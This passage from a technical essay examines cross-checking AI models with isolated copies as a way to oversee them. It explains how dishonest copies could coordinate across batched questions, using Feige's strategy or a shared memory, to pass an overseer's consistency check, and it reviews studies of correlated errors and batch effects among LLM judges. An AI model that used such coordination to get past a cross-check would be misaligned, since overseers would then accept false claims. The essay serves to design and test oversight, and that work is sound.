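| All in one prompt | All of its questions | 1/2 | At least 1 in 1,024 | At least 5.5% |
| One conversation, in order | Its first i questions | 1/4 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 2.1% |
| A fresh copy for each question | Only question i | 1/4 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 2.1% |

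The figures for a single prompt come from playing the pairs two at a time with Feige's strategy.

In the conversation, Bob has to answer the first question before he sees the second, so he can't use y₂ as his guess for x₁. The two conversations can run at different speeds, but they must go through the pairs in the same order. Suppose Alice receives pair 1 first and Bob receives pair 2 first, and both know this. Bob then already has y₂ when he answers pair 1, and Alice already has x₁ when she answers pair 2. This is enough for them to use Feige's strategy and win both pairs half the time. An overseer who reverses one copy's list to even out the effects of question order therefore makes the attack possible again.

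With fresh copies, the product bound follows in a few lines. Let v be the value of one copy of the game.

1. Fix all the random bits that the copies use. The copy that receives xᵢ sees no other question, so its answer is a function of xᵢ alone. Likewise, the answer to yᵢ is a function of yᵢ alone.
2. Whether the copies win pair i therefore depends only on (xᵢ, yᵢ), and they win it with probability at most v.
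3. The overseer draws the pairs independently, so the wins are independent and the copies win all n with probability at most vⁿ.
4. This holds for every setting of the random bits, so it also holds on average.

Because the wins are independent, an overseer who tolerates some failures can use the binomial distribution, as in the last column of the table.

The bound vⁿ requires fresh copies on only one side. Suppose each of Alice's questions goes to a fresh copy, but a single Bob receives his whole list in one prompt. Once the random bits are fixed, Alice's answer functions are fixed too, so Bob is effectively a single prover playing n separate games. A single prover does no better by seeing all the questions at once, so the bound still holds.

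Where fresh copies need only a handful of pairs, the general theorem for batches can require millions, and more still for free-text replies.

The proof requires each copy to be isolated from the other questions. A memory feature that carries notes between conversations, or a file that several copies can edit, could expose a fresh copy to those questions. Reusing stored computation for the text that all the prompts share, such as the claim and the contract, is safe as long as that text contains no questions, and it avoids much of the extra processing.

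### Copies that make the same honest mistake

Two copies of a model can agree on a false answer without coordinating if the model has learned a misconception. Using a fresh copy for each question prevents coordination across a batch, which requires a copy's answer to one question to depend on the others in its list. Fresh copies do not prevent agreement from a shared misconception, because the copies can give the same wrong answer to a single question.

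*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measures how often models err together. Twenty-eight models approved or rejected items with known answers in four tasks: checking facts, mathematical solutions, programs and common misconceptions. Each model judged every item once at temperature zero and three times with some randomness, for 174,384 votes. On a scale where 1 means that a shared factor fully determines the errors, repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. For openly available models from different families, the average was about 0.6.

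Li and Hai also prove that shared errors weaken a rule that requires every copy to approve. Suppose each of five copies wrongly approves 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, all five would approve only one false claim in 100,000. If they all approve the same 10%, all five still approve 10% of false claims, and adding more copies that make the same errors doesn't help.

Using different models helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

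- On the first set, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance.
- On the second set, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

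The pattern holds for recent frontier models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with known preferences. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.56. A common formula converts n judges with this correlation into an equivalent number of independent ones:

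n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For three judges with ρ = 0.56, it gives 1.4.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) applies the formula to copies of the same model making forecasts. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares three agents that debate for twelve rounds with three that reconsider their answers separately.

| Group | Number of models or copies | Equivalent independent voters |
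|---|---|---|
| Agents after a debate (*Who Convinced Whom?*) | 3 | 1.02–1.07 |
| Agents reflecting separately (*Who Convinced Whom?*) | 3 | 1.70–2.10 |
| Copies of one forecasting model (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture*) | 10 | 1.4 |
| Frontier judges from three companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Frontier and smaller open judges together (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 3.8 |

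The mixed panel of eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs by majority vote, and the three frontier judges were right on 93.3%, so a panel with more independent voters is not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues did not find out why the frontier judges share so many errors. Controlling for how difficult the items were for smaller models hardly changed the correlation.

### How a batch changes answers and verdicts

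An honest model's answer to one question can also depend on the other questions in its list. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested this with five openly available models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each model judged 2,000 items per task, both alone and in random batches of 25. The three tasks were to decide whether online comments were harmful, whether short student answers were correct, and how many stars a review deserved.

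Placing the same items in new batches changed 11–22% of the yes-or-no decisions about harm and student answers. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4%. For four larger models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6–15% of decisions. The five smaller models changed only 3–4% of their decisions on star ratings, an easier task.

Overall accuracy barely changed, because a new batch introduced roughly as many errors as it removed. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) gives an example in which a model chose studies for a literature review. Batching raised the overall score from 0.37 to 0.46, but only 29 of the 101 studies the model newly included belonged in the review.

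Xie and Alanwar graded each batch in nine different orders and took a majority vote, but 52–60% of the changes between batches remained. They also edited the model's output partway through and showed that both the text of the other items and the model's earlier verdicts affect its next verdict.

An overseer that requires agreement on every question may reject honest copies, because a copy's answer can depend on the other questions in its batch. Suppose two honest copies receive the same twenty questions, mixed with different other questions, and this alone makes them disagree on each with probability 15%. If these disagreements are independent, the copies agree on all twenty only about 4% of the time. Tolerating a few disagreements reduces these false alarms, but it also makes it easier for dishonest copies to pass.

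Batching can affect the overseer as well. If a language model marks all twenty pairs in one prompt, one pair may influence its verdict on another, and the theorems don't cover this effect. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that judging several criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of its two judges also became more likely to approve, including when it should have refused. An overseer can avoid the problem by marking each pair in a separate prompt, or with an ordinary program if the answers are short enough.

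The evidence on whether batching makes models less capable is mixed. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave 34 reasoning models several problems at once. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on hard competition mathematics fell from 81.7% for single problems to an average of 52.5% for two to five at a time. Its accuracy on easy arithmetic problems hardly changed with up to twelve at a time.

*Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on a mixed collection of benchmarks. With fifteen questions per prompt, average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%, and the models used 76% fewer words of reasoning. On single questions, they sometimes kept rechecking a correct answer until they ran out of time, which counted as a failure. More than a third of DeepSeek-R1's gain came from a single benchmark, where its accuracy rose from 71%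 to 97%. The two studies used different tasks, and none of these batching experiments tested the strongest models of 2026.

### What experiments with two provers have tested

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained language models to act as provers and verifiers. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, and the provers were copies of the stronger GPT-4o. Half the programs contained an inserted bug. The paper compares several protocols, including one with a single prover and one with two provers that could not see each other's conversations with the verifier.

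With either protocol, the verifier was about 11% more accurate than one trained alone. The two-prover protocol had the fewest programs on which the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts. However, a change to the training method made the verifier much more accurate even without provers. In a simpler graph-comparison task, verifiers learned to use one prover almost perfectly but gained nothing from two.

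In their theory, the provers can share a plan and random bits, and a protocol is sound if it holds against every such pair. In their experiments, they tested the verifier only against provers they had trained, and they did not compare asking questions in a batch with asking them one at a time.

Apparently no one has published a test of whether language models coordinate across a batch of cross-check questions. The nearest work is *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models that can't communicate converge on the same obvious choice, as two people might both go to the main station after losing each other in a city. That ability would help copies of a model settle on a joint plan, but the plan in Feige's game also requires each copy to use one question to answer another.

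Feige's game would make a simple test. Two isolated copies, told to win both pairs, would play 400 times with both questions in one prompt and 400 times with a fresh copy for each question. Without coordination across the pairs, they should win both pairs about 100 times out of 400 at best, and with Feige's strategy about 200 times. The test should also include unfamiliar games, since Feige's strategy may be in the models' training data. Success would only show that the models can coordinate when told to win. Testing whether they do so unprompted would require giving them a false claim to defend and comparing how often it passes the cross-check when the questions are batched with how often it passes when each question goes to a fresh copy.
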